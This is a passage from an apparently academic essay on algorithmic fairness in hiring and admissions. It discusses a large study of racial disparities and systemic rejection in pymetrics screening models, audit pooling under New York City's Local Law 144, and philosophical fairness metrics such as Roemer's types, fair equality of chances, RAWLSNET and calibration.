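| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 2.03% |
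| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1.09% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, gives 26% and 15% as shares of black and Asian applicants, but they are shares of applications. If the models had recommended black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as applicants from the most successful group, another 11,513 black and 29,320 Asian applications would have advanced.

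Pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity. Stanford HAI gives the example of a hypothetical tool that often recommends black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 50% of group A and 70% of group B for warehouse jobs, and 70% of group A and 50% of group B for finance jobs. The pooled rate is 60% for both groups, but within each job the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule.

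In the real data, pooling seems mainly to have averaged large gaps in some positions with smaller gaps in others. In computer and mathematical jobs, for example, the overall ratio for black applicants was 0.81, just above the cut-off, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Disparities in opposite directions probably did not cancel out neatly, because only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, compared with 82 for black applicants.

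Pooling can also create a disparity that no employer caused. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of applicants from each group for warehouse jobs and 20% from each group for finance jobs. If 90% of group A apply to the warehouse and 10% to finance, and group B does the reverse, the pooled rates are 74% for group A and 26% for group B, even though the tool recommends both groups at the same rate for each job.

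### What the race data leave open

About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their figures understate the total harm, because the missing applicants include more black and Asian people and because the study had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differed from those who did not.

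The data also come from many countries. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country of residence, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. A position that fails the four-fifths rule may therefore not be subject to American law.

The researchers do not know how well anyone would have done the job, so nobody can tell from these data whether the models satisfied equalized odds. Nobody can tell whether the bottleneck was legitimate in Fishkin's sense either, because that depends on whether the games predict job performance.

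The data also do not show what caused the disparities. The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guesses that a game measuring risk tolerance may play a part. Players pop balloons, and someone who has known poverty may approach risk differently. If so, part of the gap would come from unequal circumstances long before the application. Bana also suspects that the employees the models were trained on were not very diverse, but she stresses that the study contains no causal evidence. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

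### Rejected everywhere

In the strictest form of monoculture, two employers use the same model. The study found 42 models that more than one company used, but few people applied to two companies that shared a model. Most of the overlap came from the vendor storing each person's game results and reusing them for up to 330 days, so different models often scored the same performance.

Bommasani and colleagues compared the observed rate of systemic rejection with the rate expected if firms' decisions were independent. If Maria applies to three firms, the observed rate is how often people like her are rejected by all three. The baseline is how often three different people, one chosen at random from each firm's applicants, would all be rejected. It accounts for how selective each firm is but removes any link between the firms' decisions about the same person.

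Systemic rejection was more common than the baseline predicted, no matter how many positions people applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. The study's own baseline differs somewhat from these estimates because it uses each position's actual rejection rate.

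The result for four positions is based on much more data than the more striking result for ten. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people, while 35,712 people applied to four, and roughly 3,600 of them received no recommendation. Most applicants, 84%, applied to just one position. The data exclude applications to employers that did not use pymetrics, so people who received no recommendation may have found work elsewhere.

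To see whether systemic rejection is also common without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment. Between 2019 and 2021, the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and recorded which received callbacks. Bommasani's team treated résumés with the same name, race, sex and certain other characteristics as one applicant.

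| Number of applications | Applicants | No callbacks if decisions were independent | No callbacks observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The observed rates were close enough to the baseline that chance could explain the differences. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single provider.

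The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and unconnected employers will often agree about who is weak. Some of the extra systemic rejection could come from that agreement rather than from the shared vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure applicants' quality and that this affects their finding. A better test would send the same real applicants through several unrelated vendors. Still, one vendor could plausibly produce repeated rejections by reusing game results, whether or not those applicants could do the jobs.

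### Applying more widely

An applicant might escape systemic rejection by sending more applications. Observed data cannot directly test this because they do not include how an employer would have treated someone who never applied. But an algorithm gives the same output for the same input, so pymetrics could run its models on people who had not applied. At the researchers' request, it evaluated a random sample of 1,000 applicants with 495 models and obtained usable results for 939.

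No one in the sample failed every one of the vendor's 495 models. The least successful person still received a recommendation from 52 of them, or 11%.

Because people do not apply for every job, the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they took the models that had screened that person and added every model that shared an applicant with any of those models. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's set. The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% only after 25 draws, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

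Sending 25 applications would be a large change in behaviour. Of the 3.4 million people in the data, only 19 applied to 20 or more pymetrics positions. The figure of 25 is also an average over the sample, so it is less reassuring for the people the models recommend least often. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, they would still have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendations. A recommendation leads only to consideration by a recruiter, so an applicant would need to send more applications to be confident of an interview.

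### Local Law 144 and pooled audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law aimed specifically at hiring algorithms. It requires bias audits that compare groups' selection rates. The city's guidance allows a vendor to give an independent auditor historical data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge the data before calculating the ratios between those rates. If so, an employer whose own position was one of the 82 with adverse impact on black applicants could receive a pymetrics audit showing a passing ratio of 0.90. According to research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, employers' discretion over whether they count as covered also weakens the law.

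Employers and buyers of such software are likely to trust an audit that finds no bias. Bana told Smith that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice because its published audits found no measurable bias.

There is a reasonable case for some pooling, because small samples are poor evidence. If a position has 20 applicants from each group and the model recommends 12 from one and 8 from the other, the ratio is 0.67, but the difference could easily arise by chance. With 100 applicants from each group and the same rates, the difference would be statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this and counted 82 positions with adverse impact on black applicants. Without the correction, they would have counted 136.

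These problems justify combining similar jobs at one employer when each has few applicants, but not mixing warehouse jobs at one company with finance jobs at another when there is enough data to test them separately. An auditor could report separate results for each position with many applicants and a pooled result for the rest.

Separate audits would miss systemic rejection, because all three employers in the opening example could pass a position-by-position audit while rejecting the same 418 people. The EEOC's yearly workforce counts would not help, since they are anonymous totals that nobody can link across employers. A vendor does have linked records, and Bommasani and colleagues propose that regulators use their investigative powers to get them and that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access. They worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing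 data voluntarily.

Regulators who found systemic rejection might not be able to act on it. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as race, sex and age, but the people an algorithm repeatedly rejects may have nothing in common except how they play a game used to screen applicants.

### Varying the errors

Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness to make rejections less uniform. They imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom ten are well qualified. One model identifies all ten except Juan, and another identifies all ten except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer instead chooses between the two models at random for each applicant, Juan and Alice each have an even chance of an interview every time they apply. After three applications, each has a seven in eight chance of at least one interview, and each employer still identifies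 nine of the ten on average.

Randomness helps only if equally good models rate the same people differently. If the models all rely on the same games, they may make the same mistakes. Randomness also does not create jobs, so Juan's gain comes at Alice's expense at some employers. It spreads the risk of error across applicants, which matters most when one more rejection would leave a person with no options.

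Employers may themselves benefit from using different hiring methods. Jain and colleagues cite a result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than each employer's own method. When all employers rank people in the same order, they compete for the same few candidates, each of whom can take only one job.

Bana recommends that employers let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. This would give a chance to some people whom the algorithm would have rejected everywhere. If employers hired some of them and recorded their performance, they could also begin to estimate the true and false positive rates that are missing from the pymetrics data.

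## Metrics derived from theories of opportunity

Computer scientists designed demographic parity and equalized odds to find or prevent discrimination in predictions, and philosophers compared them with equal opportunity mostly afterwards. Some researchers have instead started from a theory of equal opportunity and asked what it requires of a decision.

### Circumstance and effort

Economists who study equal opportunity divide the causes of a person's success into circumstances and effort. Circumstances are things the person should not be held responsible for, such as race or parents' wealth. "Effort" here means everything that can justify unequal results, which on some views includes talent. Opportunities are equal when people with the same effort have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances.

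Heidari and colleagues applied this idea to predictions. They compare what a person gets from a decision with what that person's effort justifies:

advantage = actual benefit − benefit that effort justifies

An imperfect predictor gives some people more than their effort justifies and others less. Equal opportunity requires these advantages and disadvantages to have the same distribution in every group, among people with the same effort. This requirement does not define effort or benefit, and different definitions lead to different metrics.

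Suppose the employer in the running example counts the ability to do the job well as effort and the job itself as the benefit. A good worker has an advantage of 0 if hired and −1 if rejected, while a poor worker has +1 if hired and 0 if rejected. With the original single threshold, 20% of good workers in group A and 40% in group B have an advantage of −1. Among poor workers, 20% in group A and 10% in group B have an advantage of +1. Removing both gaps gives equalized odds. If the employer instead thinks every applicant has the same claim to the job, effort is the same for everybody and only the selection rates have to match.

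| Metric | What counts as effort | What counts as the benefit | Rates in the running example, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Nothing, since everyone has the same claim | Being selected | 56% and 25% selected |
| Equalized odds | The target | Being selected | 80% and 60% of good workers selected, 20% and 10% of poor workers |
| Predictive parity, for selected and rejected people | Being selected | The target | 86% and 72% of selected people do well, 27% and 16% of rejected people would have |
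| Equal accuracy | Nothing, since everyone has the same claim | The size of the error | 20% and 19% of decisions mistaken |

Equal accuracy is flawed, as Heidari and colleagues point out, because it treats a mistake that gets someone a job the same as a mistake that denies someone a job.

Predictive parity requires the strangest assumption, that a prediction about people can represent their effort. Heidari and colleagues defend it with two examples. In the first, the law punishes equally drunk drivers equally, whether or not they crash, on the grounds that they are responsible for the risk and a crash is mainly luck. In the second, software predicts whether students on an online course will pass a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to try again, so passing is the benefit. The software bases its predictions on how the students have studied, so the predictions are a plausible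 measure of effort, and "pass" predictions should be correct equally often in each group. The assumption is much less plausible in hiring, where it would mean that applicants deserve whatever the employer predicts about them.

What counts as effort also matters in Williams's warrior society. If strength counts as effort, the contest is fair, because it satisfies equalized odds. But few people would hold a hungry child responsible for being weak. If all the children have an equal claim to become warriors, the right metric is demographic parity, which the contest fails badly.

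Arif Khan and colleagues saw the impossibility results as a symptom of unfair life chances. Heidari and colleagues instead argue that equalized odds and predictive parity conflict because they rest on different views of what people are accountable for. Usually at most one of those views suits a given decision, so an employer who has settled on one has no moral reason to want both metrics.

### Ranking people within their type

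Visible effort, such as years of study, depends partly on circumstances. Roemer therefore sorted people into "types" with similar circumstances and measured each person's effort by their rank within their type, as the luck egalitarian college did with Alice and Bob.

The method's effect on selection rates is easier to see with whole groups of applicants. Suppose 1,000 children of graduates and 1,000 children of non-graduates apply to a college with 400 places. Scores are spread evenly between 400 and 800 for graduates' children and between 300 and 600 for non-graduates' children.

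| | Graduates' children | Non-graduates' children |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the 70th percentile | 680 | 510 |
| Score at the 80th percentile | 720 | 540 |
| Places with one cut-off for everyone (640) | 400 | 0 |
| Places for the top fifth of each type | 200 | 200 |

A non-graduate's child who scores 540 has outscored 80% of their type, because 540 is 240 points above the bottom of a 300-point range. A graduate's child who scores 680 has outscored only 70% of theirs, so on Roemer's measure the applicant with 540 has the stronger claim. Admitting the top 20% of each type gives both the same selection rate and sets the cut-offs at 720 for graduates' children and 540 for non-graduates' children.

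When the types are the protected groups, Roemer's method therefore satisfies demographic parity. It is also stricter than parity, because the college must take the highest scorers of each type, while parity would let it draw names at random. When the types are defined by other circumstances, the method can violate parity. Ranking applicants within groups defined by parents' education equalizes the selection rates of graduates' and non-graduates' children, but if black applicants score lower than white applicants whose parents had the same education, their selection rate will still be lower. The college could define types by race as well, but each added circumstance makes the types smaller and the ranks less reliable. Texas's guarantee of admission for the top tenth of every high school class is roughly Roemer's method with each school as a type.

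In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2023) leaves it to the researcher to specify the kind of advantage, the relevant circumstances and the feasible policies.

Heidari and colleagues classify predictive parity as a case of Roemer's theory, but it fits the theory poorly. Their proof treats "selected" and "rejected" as the only two ranks. If an employer selects 56% of group A and 25% of group B, someone 40% of the way down their group's ranking is selected if they are in group A but not if they are in group B. Comparing the people selected from each group therefore does not compare people of equal rank.

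They also used Roemer's theory to develop a new metric. One decision rule is rarely best for people at every rank, so they average the benefit across each group and choose the rule that maximizes the worst-off group's average, within a limit on prediction errors. This permits inequality when it helps the worst-off, which avoids the levelling-down objection. They tested the metric on crime predictions, using a dataset of 1,994 American communities. An existing method quickly removed the gaps in prediction errors between majority-white communities and the rest, but it did very badly on the disadvantaged group's average benefit. The researchers made up the formulas for benefit, so the test shows only that equalizing errors can conflict with helping the disadvantaged group.

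### Is effort distributed alike?

Roemer's method attributes any difference between the types' score distributions to circumstances. He argued that nobody chooses their type, so nobody should gain or lose because of how their type performs as a whole. This amounts to assuming that effort would be distributed the same way in every type if their circumstances were the same.

The assumption is reasonable for everyone born into a large type, since there is little reason to think that non-graduates' children are naturally lazier, but it is much riskier for the people who apply. Suppose all the graduates' children apply, but only the top half of the non-graduates' children do, because the rest expect to fail. The non-graduates' children who apply score between 450 and 600. A score of 540 is at the 80th percentile of the whole type but only at the 60th among applicants, and the cut-off for the top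 fifth rises to 570. A college that ranks only its applicants would reject the person with 540 because weaker candidates had not applied.

Rank within a type also reflects more than effort. Some people in a type are more talented than others, and a strict luck egalitarian considers talent a matter of luck. Some have parents who insist on homework, an advantage the types may not capture. The philosopher Brian Barry objected to discounting such influences at all, arguing that people who work hard because their families pushed them deserve as much credit as people who work equally hard without pressure. Anyone who agrees will want to compare how hard people worked rather than how they rank.

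### Lifetime doctrines and single decisions

Arif Khan and colleagues credit this framework with inspiring their own but object that it turns theories about people's whole lives into tests of one decision. They accept its account of Roemer, including its use for predictions, but not its account of Rawls.

They are right about Rawls, and Heidari and colleagues' own conditions help to show why. In the Rawlsian version of the framework, effort must not depend on circumstances. But the ability to do a job well nearly always depends on them to some extent. If it did not, and talent and ambition were equally common in both groups, the base rates would be equal, and any employer who satisfied equalized odds would also satisfy demographic parity. Equalized odds can therefore express Rawls's principle only in a society where equalized odds also requires equal selection rates.

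The framework's defenders have better answers to the general complaint. Heidari and colleagues set out what someone would have to believe for a metric to represent equal opportunity, and a critic can use this to reject the metric. They do not recommend any of the existing metrics. An employer also has to make its own decisions, even if it has no control over schools. Arif Khan and colleagues illustrate their luck egalitarian approach with a single round of college admissions.

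Fair decisions in separate areas of life may also add up to equal opportunity overall. Calsamiglia (2009), in *Decentralizing equality of opportunity*, showed that controlling for effort in each area separately is sufficient for this. Under some conditions, rewarding equal effort equally in each area is also necessary. This result supports tests of single decisions, but only if the other areas follow the same rule, so a fair college cannot make up for unfair primary schools. Calsamiglia also concludes that most affirmative action policies may not contribute to equal opportunity. To answer her, supporters of equal selection rates would have to show that rank within a type is the right measure of effort.

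### Fair equality of chances

Two of the framework's inventors, Michele Loi and Hoda Heidari, later helped develop a principle that works with many different theories of justice. According to Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2024), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have different prospects of benefit or harm because they belong to different social groups. Write U for the benefit, J for whatever justifies it, such as need or merit, and E for an average. The principle then requires, for every value j:

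E(U | J = j, G = A) = E(U | J = j, G = B)

The principle distinguishes unfair procedures from unjust results. A court that convicts an innocent person does that person an injustice, but every real court makes some mistakes. The procedure is unfair if it convicts 30% of innocent black men and 20% of innocent white men. Convicting more innocent people born on odd dates than on even ones would not make the procedure unfair, because birth dates do not define a group that matters in social life.

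Users of the principle must take J and U from a separate theory of justice. Loi and colleagues give the example of a city that pays cash to keep children in school. If the payment is the benefit, and only children who would otherwise leave early should get it, the principle requires equalized odds. Predictive parity is harder to justify. Their example is a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and advises some of them not to race. This example justifies predictive parity only if people who ignore the warning have a weaker claim to survive, a theory they admit is unusual and oversimplified.

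They also accept that the principle may rarely favour either metric. Suppose the 2,000 people in the running example want loans instead of jobs, and that repaying raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If all applicants have an equal claim to benefit, the principle requires the average change in score to be the same in each group. Lending to 560 people from group A, of whom 480 repay, raises that group's average by 24 points. Lending to 250 from group B, of whom 180 repay, raises its average by 3. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity do not measure this gap.

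Castro and Loi argue in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that equal averages for groups do not give individuals equal chances. An employer could give every good worker in group A an 80% chance of a job, but in group B hire 80% of the good workers for certain and give the rest no chance. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups. Broome's theory of fairness, which supports lotteries between people with equal claims, would require giving each person an equal chance.

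### Changing an earlier decision

*RAWLSNET* (Liu, Shafi and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to Rawls by applying his principle to later results instead of the decision itself. It uses a Bayesian network, a map of causes that gives the probability of each event given the events that lead to it. In the main example, talent and family background affect test scores, scores and background affect admission to a prestigious college, and college and background affect the chance of a good job. The system changes only the admission probabilities, looking for values that make equally talented people equally likely to get a good job, whatever their background.

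To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose talented people from rich families have an 80% chance of a good job if they attend the college and 40% if they do not. For equally talented people from poor families, the figures are 70% and 20%. If the college admits half of the talented rich, their overall chance of a good job is 60%. To give the talented poor the same chance, it must admit a share x of them such that:

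0.7x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.6

The answer is 80%. Employers can still hire the best-qualified candidates, because the college has changed who becomes qualified. A real college sees test scores rather than talent, so RAWLSNET solves several such equations at once to find admission rates for each combination of score and background.

Sometimes there is no solution. If the college admitted 90% of the talented rich, their chance of a good job would be 76%, and to give the talented poor the same chance it would have to admit 112% of them. In such cases, RAWLSNET finds the closest possible result. In an invented example about election campaigns, good leaders from political families and other good leaders had different chances of being elected, and changing who gets funding reduced the gap from about 32 percentage points to 6.

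Liu, Shafi and colleagues also tried the method on records of students in India, using school test scores as a stand-in for talent. Among students with high scores, 62% of men and 34% of women had a good salary. In the model, redistributing internships gave both sexes a 48% chance of one. Another test used synthetic data on promotions at IBM. At four of the five levels of education, both men and women had a lower chance of promotion after the redistribution. For people with doctorates, the chance fell from 40% for men and 37% for women to 35% for both. This is another case of levelling down, which can happen because the method aims at equal chances without requiring anyone's chances to improve.

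The method's biggest problem is that nobody can observe talent directly. Early test scores depend on home life as well as talent, so using them may bring back the bias that the method is meant to remove. Liu, Shafi and colleagues suggest that experts try a proposed policy on several plausible networks. If it works in some and fails badly in others, they need more research before adopting it.

### Opportunities across generations

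Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, asked how a society would distribute opportunities if it cared only about how many people succeed, and not about equality. Their model has an advantaged and a disadvantaged class with the same distribution of ability. In each generation, society offers an opportunity, such as a college place, to a fixed share of people. A disadvantaged person who succeeds joins the advantaged class, and their children start there. Society maximizes the number of successes over all generations, but gives less weight to successes in later generations.

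Suppose 60% of people are disadvantaged. A disadvantaged person's chance of success is half their ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an advantaged person's chance is half their ability plus 0.5. There are places for 40% of people, and each generation counts 75% as much as the one before. Choosing by chance of success would give every place to the advantaged. But the least able advantaged person and the most able disadvantaged person both have a 50% chance. Giving the place to the disadvantaged person would not reduce the expected number of successes now, and if that person succeeded, their descendants would be in a class where people succeed more often. Society therefore sets a lower threshold for the disadvantaged class.

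This becomes more expensive as the disadvantaged class shrinks. When it is down to 40% of the population, the advantaged person who would lose a place has a 67% chance of success. Replacing that person with the most able disadvantaged candidate loses 17 percentage points now, which exactly cancels the expected gain for later generations. Heidari and Kleinberg call this the tipping point and give a formula for the size of the disadvantaged class at which it occurs:

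1 − (ασ/2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2τγ/(1 − γ)))

Here α is the share of people who get a place, σ is the effect of ability, τ is the head start of the advantaged class and γ is the weight given to the next generation. In the example, σ and τ are both 0.5 and γ is 0.75, so the formula reduces to 1 − 1.5α. With places for 20% of people, the tipping point is 70%. With places for two thirds or more, society keeps the lower threshold until the disadvantaged class disappears.

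The model gives people who care only about results a reason to support class-based affirmative action, but it is a weaker argument for fair life chances. At or below the tipping point, the best policy gives every place to advantaged people. Even above it, the policy never prefers a less able disadvantaged person to a more able advantaged one. Because ability has the same distribution in both classes, the disadvantaged class's selection rate never exceeds the advantaged class's, whereas Roemer's method would make the two rates equal.

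These results hold only if no other force pushes people into the disadvantaged class faster than it lifts them out. In Heidari and Kleinberg's simulations, such a force makes affirmative action permanently necessary. They also assume that society can observe ability perfectly and that success depends on a person's current class, not their parents' class. They warn against basing policy on such models alone.

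### The data each approach needs

| Approach | Data it needs | Hardest part to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Roemer's ranking | Scores and circumstances for everyone in each type | Scores of people who never apply |
| Fair equality of chances | Each person's group, claim and benefit | Whether a person had a valid claim |
| RAWLSNET | Talent, background, education and jobs, and how each affects the others | Talent |
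| Heidari and Kleinberg's model | Success rates by ability and class, and movement between classes over generations | Ability, and how much weight to give the future |

A college could use Roemer's method with data it can already collect on applicants' scores and their parents' education, though ranking only applicants introduces error. The school payments are harder to audit because the city cannot tell whether a child who receives the cash and stays in school would have left without it. RAWLSNET requires records that track people from school to work, and Heidari and Kleinberg's model requires records that link parents to children. A government might be able to assemble such records from school and tax data, but an employer could not, and neither would have a direct measure of talent.

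## Can the metrics stand in for opportunity?

Nobody can observe talent directly, and few institutions can follow people from school into work, so checking whether opportunities are equal requires a proxy that is easier to measure. Demographic parity and equalized odds are candidates because they are easy to calculate. A usable proxy should change when opportunity changes, and it should distinguish between causes of inequality that need different remedies. It should also stay informative once people start trying to score well on it.

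### Testing the proxies

Demographic parity tracks changes in opportunity better than equalized odds does. When better schools raised group B's base rate in the hiring example, the gap in selection rates halved. The employer's error rates stayed the same, so an auditor who checked only equalized odds would have missed the improvement.

Neither metric distinguishes between causes. In the hiring example, bad schools and biased supervisors produced identical figures, although the first problem requires better teaching and the second requires better ratings.

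Both metrics are also easy to satisfy without improving anyone's opportunities. An employer can reach parity by picking applicants from group B at random, which does nothing to improve the schools. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, calls this "news management", which means changing the evidence without changing what it is evidence of. For example, raising white defendants' risk scores could equalize false positive rates in COMPAS, but Black defendants would be as likely as before to be wrongly rated high-risk.

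Fleisher thinks the metrics are still useful if people treat them as evidence of fairness or unfairness rather than as definitions of fairness. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a result is when a system is unfair than when it is fair. Suppose half of all employers screen applicants unfairly, and 80% of those have a large gap in selection rates. If only 20% of fair employers have such a gap, finding one raises the probability of unfair screening from 50% to 80%. If 70% of fair employers have one, because base rates differ almost everywhere, the probability rises only to 53%. And if a law forces every employer to close its gap, auditors can no longer use the gap to distinguish fair employers from unfair ones.

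### Equal outcomes as a sign of equal chances

The case for demographic parity as a proxy starts from the assumption that talent is equally common in every group. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, develops it from Rawls's principle that social class should not affect anyone's prospects of getting a good position. Testing that principle directly would mean asking whether an applicant would have got the job if they had been born into a richer family. But nobody has a causal model of society good enough to answer that, and mistakes in a model are hard to spot. Buijsman therefore uses parity as a simpler test, since equally talented groups with equal opportunities should end up with equal shares of the good positions. *Relative notions of fairness* similarly argues that individual differences in ability and ambition may cancel out across large groups, so unequal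 outcomes are a good sign that opportunities were unequal at some point.

This reasoning makes a parity gap evidence of unequal opportunity, but it does not make parity evidence of equal opportunity, because a quota or a random draw would also produce equal selection rates. The argument is also about whole populations, while an employer's selection rates cover only applicants. Finally, it assumes that the groups want the same thing. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that targeted advertisements may tell rich people about things they can afford and steer poor people towards payday loans, so showing both groups the same number of advertisements would not benefit them equally.

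Buijsman goes further and suggests that enforcing parity may be the best way to make opportunities more equal while base rates are unequal. He limits this claim to jobs, education and other positions that lead to further advantages, and he accepts that parity makes decisions less accurate. Whether parity works depends on how favourable decisions affect the people who receive them. In one earlier example of repeated hiring, it stopped the gap in base rates from growing but did not narrow it. In lending, it can lower the disadvantaged group's credit scores.

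A large national gap between groups in who holds good jobs is reasonable evidence that chances were unequal somewhere. It is much weaker evidence about any one employer, and an employer that closes its own gap has not shown that chances have become equal.

### How much one employer owes

An employer might reply that it never claimed to provide equal life chances. It might add that it did not run the schools or set the taxes that funded them, and that it answers only for its own decisions. *Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes three views of equal opportunity that help to assess this defence. They differ in who has to act and who bears the burden.

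| View | What equal opportunity requires | Who pays | Rough statistical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Treat people alike if they are similarly qualified now | Nobody, since better selection also helps the employer | Similar decisions for similar individuals |
| Middle | At important moments, discount differences that past injustice caused | The decision maker, who may pass on the cost | Several, including equal error rates |
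| Broad | Organize society so that people of equal ability and ambition can do equally well | Taxpayers | Demographic parity |

There is a good argument for the narrow view. An employer who makes up for bad schools pays for a problem that others caused, and may get nothing back, because a recruit who needs a year of training could leave for a competitor as soon as it ends. Applicants who are better qualified today can also reasonably object to losing a job because someone else would have been better qualified in a fairer world.

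Supporters of the middle view answer that some decisions change people's lives so much that those who make them should bear part of the burden. A university can offer summer classes to students from poor schools, for example, even though those students may get lower grades throughout their degrees and only catch up once they are working. Buijsman adds that companies are part of society, so a society cannot live up to Rawls's principles if only its government follows them. But the middle view does not specify how much of a difference to discount. Taken to its limit, it would require a bank to lend a large sum to someone who cannot repay it, on the grounds that they could have repaid it if their ancestors had not been oppressed. The view is more reasonable in hiring when the employer can teach the missing skills.

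Suppose the employer with 900 places hires 450 people from each group. At least 150 recruits from group B cannot yet do the job, and training them at $10,000 each would cost at least $1.5 million. On the middle view, the employer may owe some of this money, while on the broad view, the government should pay it. The table links demographic parity to the broad view, but if a law required parity without a subsidy, the employer would pay for the training instead of taxpayers.

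The narrow-scope defence therefore justifies employers' conduct better than it justifies the metrics. If an employer owes applicants only consistent treatment, the natural test is whether similar applicants get similar decisions, and neither demographic parity nor equalized odds measures that. The textbook links equal error rates to the middle view because wrongful rejections are a burden, and a group that bears more of them may fall further behind. It calls error rates a good starting point for investigating this, but adds that a gap alone does not show which remedy to use. Suppose one group has less secure jobs and defaults on loans mainly after sudden layoffs. If nobody can predict the layoffs, better data will not equalize the lender's error rates, and more secure jobs would do more good than a change to the lender's approval threshold.

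### Hedden's coins

Some philosophers doubt that the metrics measure fairness even in a single decision. The best-known argument for this is Hedden's coin example. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* gives the full version, in which 40 people with labelled coins are randomly assigned to the two rooms.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with a 40% chance |
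| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads (selection rate) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity even though the base rates are equal, nobody has mistreated anyone, and no other method would predict better. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, he rejects all but calibration as requirements of fairness.

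The example also doesn't defeat the argument for parity as a sign of equal chances between large groups. Chance alone gave the rooms different selection rates, but the rooms are tiny. If chance assigned a million people to each room, their mixes of coins would be almost identical, and so would their selection rates. A large gap between large groups therefore still needs an explanation. Hedden himself accepts that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk.

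Another reply is that a coin's label states that coin's own chance of landing heads, while a lender relies on other people's records. Hertweck (2023) summarizes this objection in *People are not coins*, drawing on a paper she wrote with Eleonora Viganò and others. Fleisher answers that the example can be changed so that each factory run produces identical coins, and the labels come from how earlier coins in the same run landed. The predictions then rely on other coins' records, but they can still violate the metrics without any apparent unfairness.

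However, the difference between coins and people also matters because of a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls evidentiary unfairness. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default, so a poor person who would certainly repay has trouble showing it, while an equally reliable rich person does not. Coins don't have this problem, because their labels are always right. Unequal error rates can reveal that good borrowers in one group have more trouble proving themselves, even if the lender has used all its data properly.

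### What a calibrated score means

Hedden defends calibration by arguing that a score should have the same value as evidence whatever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024) replies in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives people in eight groups of equal size a risk score of 8, which should mean an 80% chance of the outcome.

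| Race and age | Men with the outcome | Women with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, since 80% of the black people and 80% of the white people have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, since the figures are 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we go by her race or her age, 67.5% by her sex, and 70% by all three together. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and calibration by race does not solve it.

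Checking calibration in more groups helps but cannot remove the difficulty, because for any imperfect algorithm someone could define a group containing only the people it got wrong, and the scores would not be calibrated for that group. Hu adds that if officials knew the right reference class for each person, they could look up that person's chance directly and would not need calibration.

Her argument defeats the claim that calibration makes two individuals' scores mean the same thing, but it is weaker against using calibration to check how an algorithm treats a particular group. If 80% of white people with a score of 8 had the outcome but only 60% of black people did, an auditor would have good reason to worry, even though neither figure would be right for each person in the group. As with the other metrics, though, an algorithm can fail calibration for innocent reasons. Fleisher imagines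 a city that gives every house the highest risk score for lead paint, because removing the paint is cheap and missing it could poison a child. Black families more often live in houses with lead paint, so the same score means a higher risk for them than for white families. Nobody has reason to complain, because every home is treated.

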